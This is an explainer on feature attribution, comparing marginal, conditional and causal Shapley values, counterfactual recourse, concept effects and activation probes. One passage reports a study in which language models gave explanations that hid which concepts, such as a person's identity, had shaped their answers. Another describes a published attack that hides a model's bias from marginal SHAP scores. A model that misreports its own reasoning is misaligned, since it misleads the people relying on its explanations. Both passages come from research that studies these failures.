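Since back-door adjustment on complete records gives the same result, "observational" and "interventional" describe the quantity here, not how the analyst collects the data.

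Their smallest example has two yes/no inputs and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each value occurs half the time. The model outputs 1 at the point (1, 1) and 1/2 on average, so the two features share a difference of 1/2. Under the conditional version, learning either feature reveals the other and raises the expected output to 1. Each feature therefore adds 1/2 when learned first and 0 when learned second, so it receives the average, 1/4. Under the marginal version, learning x₂ leaves the expected output at 1/2, so x₁ receives 1/2 and x₂ receives 0.

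Janzing and colleagues point out that this doesn't violate Shapley's guarantee that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the guarantee applies to the value function, not the model. The conditional value function changes when we learn x₂, even though f doesn't depend on x₂.

The argument had practical consequences for SHAP, the most widely used software for these scores. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional expectation, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal expectation was the right quantity to use, and that more accurate estimates of the conditional expectation would make the explanations worse. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal version now dominates in recent research and in the most popular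 packages, and that SHAP's developers have adopted it for its causal interpretation.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found the marginal credits more accurate. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its deviation from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much conditional credits can differ from marginal ones, but not that marginal credits are the right standard.

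Both kinds of credit depend on the population. Suppose a model adds two independent features that each take the value 1 or 2, and that the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 20%. For a case with both at 2, the first feature receives 0.1 and the second 0.8, although the model treats them identically. Some researchers regard this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues defend the unequal credits because the second value is further from its average and so accounts for more of the unusual output.

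### How correlation moves credit

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies the linear model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). Suppose each feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation r. The marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the value of r.

For the conditional credits, we need the expected value of each feature given the other. If we learn that x₂ = 1, we expect x₃ to be r, so the expected output is 2 + 3r. If we learn that x₃ = 1, it is 3 + 2r. If we learn both, it is 5. The feature x₁ is independent of the others and keeps its credit of 1. The other two receive:

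- x₂: ½[(2 + 3r) + (5 − 3 − 2r)] = 2 + r/2
- x₃: ½[(3 + 2r) + (5 − 2 − 3r)] = 3 − r/2

With r = 0.8, the credits are 2.4 and 2.6. As r approaches 1, both approach 2.5, even though one coefficient is larger. With r = 0, the two versions give the same credits, as they do whenever the features are independent.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right way to remove a feature depends on whether the user wants to understand a particular model or the patterns in the data. They support this with three studies.

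In the first, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). BMI received zero marginal credit but nonzero conditional credit, because it correlates with features the model uses. Including BMI in the explanation also reduced the conditional credit of the other features. Conditional credit can therefore change when the analyst adds a feature to the explanation, without any change to the model.

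Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias. If a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps features that stand in for it, conditional credits can reveal the connection. They acknowledge that an analyst could also find it by checking the correlations directly. A non-zero credit would not show whether the model uses a stand-in for ethnicity or a feature that merely correlates with it.

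The second study used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced, one at a time, up to ten of them with the population mean. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

This result follows almost directly from the definition of the marginal score. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so replacing feature i with its mean lowers the log odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ the mean. This is also the feature's marginal Shapley value on the log-odds scale. An applicant who follows the marginal ranking therefore makes the largest available reduction at every step. The study confirms that conditional credits are a poor guide to changing a model's output, but it isn't independent evidence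 for the marginal score. It also tests changes to the values on the form, not to applicants' actual circumstances, and includes features such as age that applicants can't change to the average.

In the third study, the researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by marginal credit. If the Lasso drops a true cause and keeps a gene that merely correlates with it, the cause gets zero marginal credit, while conditional credit spreads over the whole group.

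Spreading credit this way also gives some to genes that have no effect, so the ranking is best treated as a list of candidates for experiments. Chen and colleagues also got a similar improvement with marginal credits by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for the conditional credits took six hours.

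### Inputs that could never occur

The main argument for conditional values is that marginal ones rely on artificial cases. If an analyst keeps an applicant's age of 20 but replaces their employment history with a 55-year-old's, the model receives an application that no real person could submit. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates the problem with a handwritten digit, which usually stops being recognisable as a digit when some of its pixels are replaced with those from another image. The "data manifold" in the title is the region of realistic inputs. In 2019, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland had already proposed ways to estimate conditional values for dependent features.

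Training does little to determine what a model does with unrealistic inputs. Consider the loan data in which income always equals postcode, so that four different rules fit the records. For an applicant with both values at 1, the credits are:

| Rule | Marginal credit: postcode, income | Conditional credit: postcode, income |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode alone decides | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Income alone decides | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
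| Both must be 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Either is enough | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The four rules are different programs, but they treat every actual applicant identically, so a supporter of conditional values can argue that their explanations should be identical too. This is reasonable if the population will never change. If it does change, the first applicant with a high income in postcode 0 will get a decision that depends on which rule the lender installed, and conditional credits can't reveal this in advance.

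Because the marginal version uses unrealistic inputs, someone can exploit it to hide a bias. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an attack of this kind that other researchers published in 2020. The attacked model bases its decisions on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, whenever the input looks realistic. The developer changes the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the sensitive feature receives no marginal credit. The score is an accurate average of the model's behaviour, but over inputs that are irrelevant to the people the model is used to judge.

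### Restricting the average to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. The analyst intervenes on the known features as before but averages only over inputs in a chosen region Z, such as the region of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

The analyst can compute it by combining known and randomly drawn values as in the marginal version, using a trained classifier to judge which combinations are realistic, and averaging the model's output over the realistic ones. The model's behaviour outside Z then has no effect on the credits, which blocks the attack.

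The drawback of this compromise is that ManifoldShap can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the loan model that uses only postcode, all four combinations of income and postcode occur when the two match 90% of the time. If Z contains all four, ManifoldShap agrees with the marginal version and gives income no credit. When income always equals postcode, Z contains only the two matching combinations. Setting income to high then leaves postcode 1 as the only realistic possibility, so the expected output is 1 and income receives 1/4, as in the conditional version.

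The same thing happens in the first population if the analyst decides that a 10% share of mismatched applicants is too small to count as realistic. Income's credit then rises from 0 to 1/4 with no change in the model. Whether an input is realistic depends on both income and postcode, so it behaves like a collider, and averaging only over realistic inputs makes income and postcode dependent again. ManifoldShap therefore prevents an unused feature from receiving credit only to the extent that Z includes combinations that separate it from the features the model uses.

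An earlier proposal multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for less. Taufiq and colleagues show that this explains the product rather than the model. With two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), the density cancels the effect of x₁, so the method gives x₁ no credit even though the model depends only on x₁.

### Estimating conditional values

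An analyst can compute a marginal value just by copying numbers from other records and running the model. A conditional value requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones for every set of known features, and ten features have 1,024 such sets. Aas and colleagues estimate these distributions by fitting normal or related families, or by giving more weight to records that resemble the case being explained. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes either learning the conditional distributions with a generative model or training a second model to predict the value function directly. Taufiq and colleagues object that such a second model is harder to train than the original.

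*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) develops confidence intervals for conditional Shapley feature importance across the whole population. The method scores each set of features by the squared error between the conditional expectation given those features and the model's output, then divides the total among the features with Shapley's formula. The conditional expectation is estimated by averaging a limited number of random draws, and noise in that average inflates the squared error. To remove this inflation, Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the error from each, and multiplies the two errors.

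One of Gnasso's simulations uses the model f = 2x₁ + x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and the unused feature x₂. The conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, because knowing x₂ accounts for 2.56 of the output's variance when x₁ is not yet known, which is the case in half of the orderings. Its marginal importance is 0. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 records each, x₂ was significant every time under the conditional method and 5% of the time under the marginal method, which is the expected rate of false alarms. Gnasso says that the two methods have different targets and that neither is better for every purpose. The paper later describes conditional importance as a statement of "model-internal feature use", which is hard to reconcile with this simulation because the model doesn't use x₂.

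The intervals were also least reliable for correlated features, where the choice between the two versions matters most. They should contain the true value 95% of the time, but for the correlated pair they did so only 77% and 70% of the time. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, they contained it 73% and 68% of the time, and collecting more data did not solve the problem. For features this closely related, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group.

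Whitehouse and colleagues provide intervals for marginal scores, but their scores explain the best possible prediction of the outcome from the features, not the output of a given program. A program returns an output for any input, even an impossible one, whereas the average outcome is undefined for people who can't exist. Their method therefore assumes that mixing values from different records never produces a combination that can't occur in the population. This assumption fails in the loan data where income always equals postcode.

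### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Correlated features cause problems even when the analyst computes every credit exactly. If two features carry nearly the same information, a trained model can rely on either, and which one may depend on the random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this to prove that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two equally good models differ in which feature they rely on more, a ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two features. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

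The paper's experiments don't establish how far apart two features' true effects must be before their ranking becomes stable. In one set of results, at a correlation of 0.9, features with true effects of 1.05 and 0.95 switched order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, and the reversals stopped once the effects were 1.10 and 0.90. In another set, features with effects of 1.10 and 0.90 switched order in 48% of comparisons.

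Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional values have the same problem when two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. Their proof supports this claim, but their experiment doesn't, because it compares two settings of the SHAP software, neither of which computes conditional values exactly. In the linear example, the gap between the credits of x₃ and x₂ is 1 in the marginal version and 1 − r in the conditional one. If retraining swapped their coefficients, both rankings would reverse, but at r = 0.9 the conditional gap would be only 0.1. This suggests that conditional credits would change order just as often, but would show more clearly that the features were nearly tied.

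The proposed remedy is to average the credits over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but it is less suitable for a rejected loan applicant, whose application went to one model. That model's marginal credits are well defined, even if another retrained model would have had different ones.

### Doubts about the whole approach

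Chen and colleagues mention a broader objection by Kumar and others, who concluded in 2020 that having two competing versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley explanations. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in the right context. This is persuasive as long as users say which context they are in, because "the importance" of a feature has more than one meaning. Causal and asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal relations among the real features, add further possibilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* addresses this variety with a checklist of choices, such as the value function, that researchers should report along with the scores.

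Even the right version doesn't show whether changing a feature would change the decision. In the table of four rules, "both must be 1" and "either is enough" have the same marginal credits. Yet changing the applicant's income to low would turn an approval into a rejection under the first rule and make no difference under the second. The applicant can't tell which is true from a credit of 1/4 for income. To find out, the auditor has to change the income field and look at the decision.

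There is also little evidence that the choice between versions helps people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, and judged whether the case was risky. The screen layout was the same for every kind of explanation.

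No version of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, conditional explanations multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Marginal explanations multiplied them by 1.11, which is too close to 1 to count as an effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind could encourage people to rely on a model without good reason.

The comparison between the two versions has two limitations. The researchers trained a network to approximate each kind of score so that they could produce explanations quickly. The network and a slower reference calculation agreed on the most important feature 80% of the time for marginal values but only 63% of the time for conditional ones, so participants saw a rougher approximation of the conditional scores. The task also measured whether people could identify risky cases, not whether they understood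 what the model had computed.

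## How does a change in the world, as opposed to a change in the input, affect a model's output?

A change in the world affects a model's output through every input that the changed variable influences, while an input intervention acts only through the one value the investigator overwrites. Changing a real-world variable may therefore change the output even if the model ignores the field that records that variable. It may also leave the output unchanged even if the model relies on that field.

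### One graph, two effects

Consider a bicycle-hire company whose model predicts daily rentals from the season and the temperature. The graph needs real-world variables, the inputs that record them, and the output:

```
World:     Season -----------> Temperature
             |                      |
             v                      v
Inputs:   Season field       Temperature field
                                    |
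                                    v
Output:                        Prediction
```

Code winter as −1, spring and autumn as 0 and summer as 1, and suppose that

- Temperature := 15 + 10 × Season + noise
- Prediction := average rentals + 20 × (Temperature − 15)

The trained model doesn't use the season field, so overwriting "autumn" with "summer" doesn't change the prediction, and the input effect of season is 0. If the season itself changed from autumn to summer, the temperature would rise by 10 degrees on average and the prediction would rise by 200 rentals, which is the world effect of season.

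*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model f = βx₂ and two features with mean 0, where the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Changing only x₁ in the input has no effect on the prediction, because f doesn't use x₁. If X₁ causes X₂, however, raising X₁ by one unit in the world changes the expected prediction by αβ. If X₂ causes X₁ instead, the data can look exactly the same, but raising X₁ in the world has no effect on the expected prediction. An auditor can therefore measure the effect of a change in the input by running the model, but needs causal knowledge from elsewhere to work out the effect of a change in the world.

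### Causal Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by adding them in every possible order. The marginal version treats each addition as an input intervention. Heskes and colleagues use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

and let the intervention act on the real features, so that the features outside S respond to it. They knowingly drop the distinction that Janzing and colleagues drew between a true feature and the number entered into the algorithm.

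They compare two days with a temperature of 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. With the equations above, the model predicts 40 fewer rentals than average on both days, and the credits are:

| | Autumn day: season, temperature | Winter day: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −40 | 0, −40 |
| Causal | 0, −40 | −100, +60 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0, −40 | −200, +160 |

If the season comes first on the winter day, the expected prediction falls by 200, because winter days average 5 degrees. The temperature then adds 160, because 13 degrees is warm for winter. If the temperature comes first, it accounts for the whole change of −40 and the season adds nothing. Causal Shapley values average the two orders, while the asymmetric version uses only the order that puts the cause first.

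Heskes and colleagues find the marginal credits counterintuitive because these credits don't reflect that 13 degrees is mild for winter and cool for autumn. But the model's output doesn't reflect this either, since it is the same on both days. The causal credits help explain how the day came to have its prediction, but the marginal credits are better for understanding what the model does with its inputs.

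The method can recover part of that second answer by splitting each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the feature takes its value and the remaining features keep their original distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the remaining features respond. Marginal values contain only the direct part. The season's −100 is entirely indirect, and the temperature's +60 is entirely direct.

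The credits depend heavily on the assumed graph. Heskes and colleagues work through four causal structures that share one observational distribution, including one with a cycle. The table gives the credit for X₁ as a fraction of αβx₁:

| True relation | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
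| A latent variable causes both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Conditional credits are the same in every row because they use only the observational distribution. Both causal versions assign X₁ zero credit when changing X₁ would not change X₂.

### Putting causes first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) had proposed a less demanding way to use causal knowledge. It drops the rule that two features which always add the same amount must receive equal credit, and averages only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. The remaining features can come in any order, so an analyst can use a few known causal relations without specifying the rest. Because the expectations are still conditional, the second column of the table cannot separate a latent common cause from mutual influence.

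Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which also feed into the prediction. An audit that only overwrote the sex field would miss most of this contribution.

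van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the same idea to medicine. Adding gene data to a clinical prediction model often improves it very little, which can suggest that genes don't matter. But genes may act through the state of the disease, which the model already contains. For their study of 845 patients with colorectal cancer, the researchers assume only that genes come before disease state, and leave the position of age, sex and tumour site open. With one feature of each kind, this permits three of the six possible orders. In a small simulation, imposing the order took the genes from half as important as a competing feature to twice as important. The data and the fitted model were the same in both calculations, so the whole difference came from the assumption.

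Adding an arrow to the causal graph can also change asymmetric credits, even when the arrow represents no causal effect. Heskes and colleagues give the example of two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With no declared order, each feature receives a credit of 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the first receives 0 and the second 1/2, although the data and the model are unchanged.

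Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object for the related reason that a cause that always comes first can never receive credit for what it contributes in combination with its effects. They also object to the symmetric causal version because it sometimes sets an effect to its observed value before setting the cause to its own, which they consider incoherent. This objection is weaker, since an intervention by definition sets a variable without its usual causes. Their alternative gives credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features, and requires the full graph.

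### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

The opposite mismatch, a large input effect with no world effect, appears in an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The measurement follows

Glucose := 85 + 0.4 × Carbohydrates + 40 × Diabetes + noise

where 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 125. If the patient ate 60 grams, the probability of diabetes is about 3%, because breakfast explains much of the reading. If the patient ate 20 grams, it is about 96%. An accurate model therefore lowers its prediction when somebody enters a larger breakfast, and ordinary Shapley values give high carbohydrate intake a negative credit. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast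 protects against diabetes.

Glucose is a collider between breakfast and diabetes, so the two become related among patients with the same reading.

A world intervention gives a different result. If a patient eats 10 more grams of carbohydrates, the carbohydrate field rises by 10 and glucose by 4. The accurate model's prediction does not change, because it depends only on glucose minus 0.4 times the carbohydrates, which stays the same.

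Martin and Haufe find that even causal Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative credit. In the equations, this credit is an average over two orders. When carbohydrates come first, glucose responds and the credit is zero. When glucose comes first, the calculation holds it at the measured value while carbohydrates change, and the prediction falls, so the credit is negative. The average correctly describes how the model uses the carbohydrate field, but it does not measure the effect of eating breakfast.

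Their own measure, cc-Shapley, keeps the usual weights but replaces the amount that a feature X adds to a set S with

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here Y is the real outcome, in this case diabetes, not the model's prediction. The analyst intervenes on the other features instead of observing them. When the analyst sets glucose from outside, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate intake provides no information about diabetes and receives no credit. Glucose keeps its credit, including credit for the extra precision that comes from knowing what the patient ate.

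In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give it negative credit because body mass index and diabetes both affect blood glucose and average blood sugar, while cc-Shapley correctly gives it positive credit. The two methods also disagree for some proteins in a set of real measurements, but the correct credits there are unknown.

The method still does not measure the effect of changing X, because X is only observed. Glucose gets credit for indicating diabetes, even though lowering it before the test would not cure the disease. Martin and Haufe accept this because a measure based on intervening on every feature would give both features zero credit in this example. The credits also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

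### From nearest counterfactual to recourse

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to do next. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision with a counterfactual input x′ that is as close as possible to the actual input x but receives the desired output:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = desired output

The result might be "your loan would have been approved with a salary of $60,000". This statement is exactly true of the program, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model. The choice of distance measure determines which of many such statements the applicant receives.

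Advice based on changing a single input can be bad if acting on it also changes other inputs. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their salary in thousands of dollars to five times their years in the current job, and requires 80 points. An applicant with a salary of $50,000 and four years in the job scores 70. Changing only the salary field to $60,000 raises the score to 80. But if the applicant gets that salary by moving to a new employer, the years fall to 0 and the score to 60. Staying in the current job for two more years without a raise would bring the score to 80.

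Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs. This is algorithmic recourse by minimal intervention:

minimise cost(action) subject to f(features after the action) = desired output

The three-step counterfactual calculation gives the features after the action. In the savings example, people save 30% of their salary, which accounts for $22,500 of the applicant's $25,000 balance. The other $2,500 reflects something particular to this person. With that amount held fixed, a salary of $85,000 is just enough for approval.

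The calculation requires the equation relating salary to balance as well as the causal graph, because different equations can have the same graph. Suppose the applicant's balance is instead always a third of their salary. The graph is unchanged, but a salary of $84,375 would now be enough, because it brings the balance to $28,125 and the total to the required $225,000. If the lender recommends that salary and the first equation is the true one, the applicant's total reaches only $223,437.50 and they are rejected again.

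*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed unless the full causal model is known. It also describes a probabilistic method that needs only the causal graph and finds actions likely to succeed. A lender with an uncertain causal model therefore has no basis for promising an applicant that an action will work. Even if the lender models the applicant's finances correctly, the action may still fail if the lender retrains its own model before the applicant returns.

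### Changing one concept in an image or a text

With images and text, the inputs are pixels and words, but people ask about concepts, such as whether a photograph shows grass or whether a review complains about the service. A concept is a real-world variable upstream of many inputs at once. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a yes/no concept C on a classifier f as

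CaCE(C, f) = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

where the expectations run over images from a stated generative process. Suppose half of a set of photographs show cows, and grass appears in 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the others. A classifier that responds only to the animal will report a cow in 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those without. If the process adds or removes grass and leaves the animals alone, both figures become 50% and the concept effect is 0.

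A description of the generative process has to include what else changes when the world changes. For example, planting grass in real fields might attract cows that eat it, which would increase the number of cows in the photographs. The effect of "grass" is therefore undefined until the intervention is described.

For text, *CEBaB* (2022) uses human edits in place of a generative process. The benchmark starts from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited them to change what the reviewer thought of one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest the same. With the edits, the dataset has about 15,000 texts. Other workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown and gave each review an overall rating from one to five stars.

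The pairs allow a direct measurement of how one aspect of a review affects a model's output. If a sentiment model gives a review two stars, and four stars after an editor changes slow service to quick service, the effect of that change is two stars. The benchmark then scores an explanation method by how close its estimate comes to the measured effect. Unlike most tests of explanations, the benchmark therefore has a known answer, but it relies on editors to change one aspect without also changing the review's tone or length in ways that affect the model's output.

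The same approach can test the reasons a language model gives for its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton, Robert Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to rewrite questions with one concept changed or removed. They estimated how much each concept affected the answers and compared these effects with the concepts that the explanations presented as influential. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found cases in which a person's identity affected the answer but the explanation mentioned only the person's behaviour. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had affected the answer. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer models do this. Automatic rewrites are also less reliable interventions than human edits, since changing one concept may alter others.

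### Predicted outcomes and real outcomes

Changing something in the world can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. In *Be Careful When Interpreting Predictive Models in Search of Causal Insights*, Eleanor Dillon, Jacob LaRiviere and colleagues (2021) simulated a software company that trains a model to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions, and used SHAP to examine the model. The model predicts that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and that customers with larger discounts are less likely to.

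In the simulated data, customers who report more bugs renew more often and customers who get larger discounts renew less often, even though bug reports have no effect on renewal and discounts increase it. Customers who need the product use it heavily, so they report more bugs and renew more often. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem less interested. The company doesn't record how much each customer needs the product, so need is a latent common cause. If a manager cancelled the discounts, the model would predict more renewals, but the company would lose customers.

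A statistical adjustment could correct a similar error about advertising, because the data included the relevant confounders. The same adjustment failed for bug reports and discounts. Measuring the model better would not have helped in either case, since SHAP had described the model accurately.

Cheng and colleagues set conditions for treating an input effect as a sign that a feature directly causes the real outcome. One condition is that no feature is a consequence of the outcome. The breakfast model breaks it, because glucose is a consequence of diabetes. The result is attractive because an analyst doesn't need to know the causal relations among the features, only that each feature comes before the outcome. A biologist may know that genes come before the protein they produce, for example, while knowing little about how the genes affect each other.

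In the subscription example, bug reports are a proxy for the customer's unrecorded need for the product, so Cheng and colleagues would accept them as a substitute for that need. This is reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up something relevant to renewal, but it doesn't help in choosing an action, because encouraging customers to report bugs would not make them need the product. The theorem also concerns only direct causes. For example, the season has no input effect on predicted rentals, but it affects real rentals through the temperature.

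Recourse can also change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. A loan applicant may be able to change a feature that correlates with repayment without becoming more likely to repay. If the applicant then gets the loan, the lender takes on more risk than it believes, and the same change may not improve an applicant's score in the next version of the model. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. This excludes some easy ways to get approved, and it requires causal knowledge about repayment as well as about the features.

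### Does explanation require the true causal model?

Karimi argues in a 2026 position paper on the causal foundations of explainable AI that every explanatory question has a correct answer, given by the true causal model. Karimi sorts explanations into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why a different input would have changed it).

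Two theorems support the position. The first is that access to the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that the true model is also necessary, since any model with a different equation or a different distribution of outside influences gets at least one question wrong.

Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the true model's prediction, so anyone who has the true model has such answers by definition. The necessity theorem assumes that for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The theorem is this assumption applied to the true model and another model.

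The assumption also excludes some harmless differences. For example, the model X := U, where U has variance 1, is equivalent to X := 2U, where U has variance 1/4 and the same shape of distribution. Every observation, intervention and counterfactual involving X comes out the same, because the models differ only in the units of U, which nobody measures. Karimi defends the assumption on the grounds that models with different arrows imply different results for some intervention. That is correct, but it doesn't cover cases like this one, where the models have the same arrows.

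Karimi anticipates the charge that the theorems are tautologies and replies that they state an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier. This is the best classifier that any amount of data could produce, and researchers use it as a reference point although they rarely have it. The comparison supports the use of a standard, but it does not show how researchers make progress towards one. They can compare two classifiers on held-out data without knowing the optimal one, but to compare two causal explanations of the world they need experiments or assumptions, which the theorems do not provide.

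The claim of necessity also applies to the six questions taken together. An auditor who asks only whether a loan model uses the income field can find out by overwriting that field and running the program, which is itself a causal model. The auditor doesn't need a separate causal model of income, postcode or employment. Karimi concedes that the causal grounding an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and that correlational methods may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. The demand that researchers state which causal question an explanation answers remains useful, and the paper would support it equally well without the theorems.

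### Working without a known graph

Methods that rely on interventions in the world are hard to apply because investigators rarely know the causal graph. Frye and colleagues call full knowledge of the causal model "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, where datasets may have hundreds or thousands of features.

Some methods need only partial causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from a partial order in which the user groups features whose relations to one another are unclear. For causal values, the user must also state whether each group has a latent common cause, which is the kind of fact users are least likely to know. The answer determines whether X₁ receives half of αβx₁ or nothing in the last two rows of the earlier table.

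Other methods learn the causal graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the PC algorithm, and so depends on that algorithm's assumptions. It then estimates each feature's effect on the target, multiplies the feature's Shapley value by the size of this effect, and rescales the results to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature with no causal path to the target therefore receives zero even if the model relies on it. This suits a user who wants to learn about the disease or market being modelled, but it is a serious fault for someone checking a model for shortcuts, because the method assigns zero to the features that the model should not be using.

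An analyst who can't tell which causal graph is correct can repeat the calculation for each plausible one. On the 13-degree winter day, the symmetric causal credit for the season is −100 if season drives temperature and 0 if a latent variable drives both. Common knowledge is enough to choose the graph in this case, but it may not be for salary and savings, or obesity and sleep apnoea. When it isn't, an honest report includes the range of credits and the causal assumption behind each end.

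## Does information found inside a network show that the network uses it?

Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. An activation can carry information about an input even if that information doesn't affect the output, and we can't tell whether it does by observing the activation.

Suppose the loan model that uses only postcode is a small neural network with two activations, h₁ and h₂:

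```
Postcode ---> h1 ---> Approve
Income -----> h2
```

Suppose a network computes h₁ := Postcode, h₂ := Income and Approve := 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂. An analyst can read every applicant's income from h₂ without error, but overwriting h₂ never changes a decision. If income matches postcode for 90% of applicants, the analyst can also read income from h₁ with 90% accuracy. The decision does depend on h₁, but the network uses h₁ only as the applicant's postcode, not as an estimate of income.

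Real networks often mix several properties in each activation. Suppose the network instead computes a := Postcode + Income and b := Postcode − Income, and approves when (a + b)/2 is 1. Both activations vary with income and both affect the decision, but income still has no effect on the decision because it cancels out in the sum.

A network can also use a property that nobody can decode from its activations. One example is the earlier model that approves an application when exactly one of two unrelated boxes is ticked, if its only activation is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. When applicants tick each box half the time, the activation gives no information about either box alone, but changing either box reverses the decision.

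### What the observational tools measure

A linear probe is a classifier trained on recorded activations. It predicts a property from w·h + c, where h is the vector of activations. The analyst fits the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how well a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property. In the first loan network, a probe for income would put all its weight on h₂, which has zero weight in the network's output.

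Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, components called attention heads take a weighted average of lists of numbers computed at that position and earlier ones. The weights, called attention weights, add up to 1. A large weight shows which position a head draws information from, but the network may still make little use of that information, because the numbers may be close to zero or later layers may discard them.

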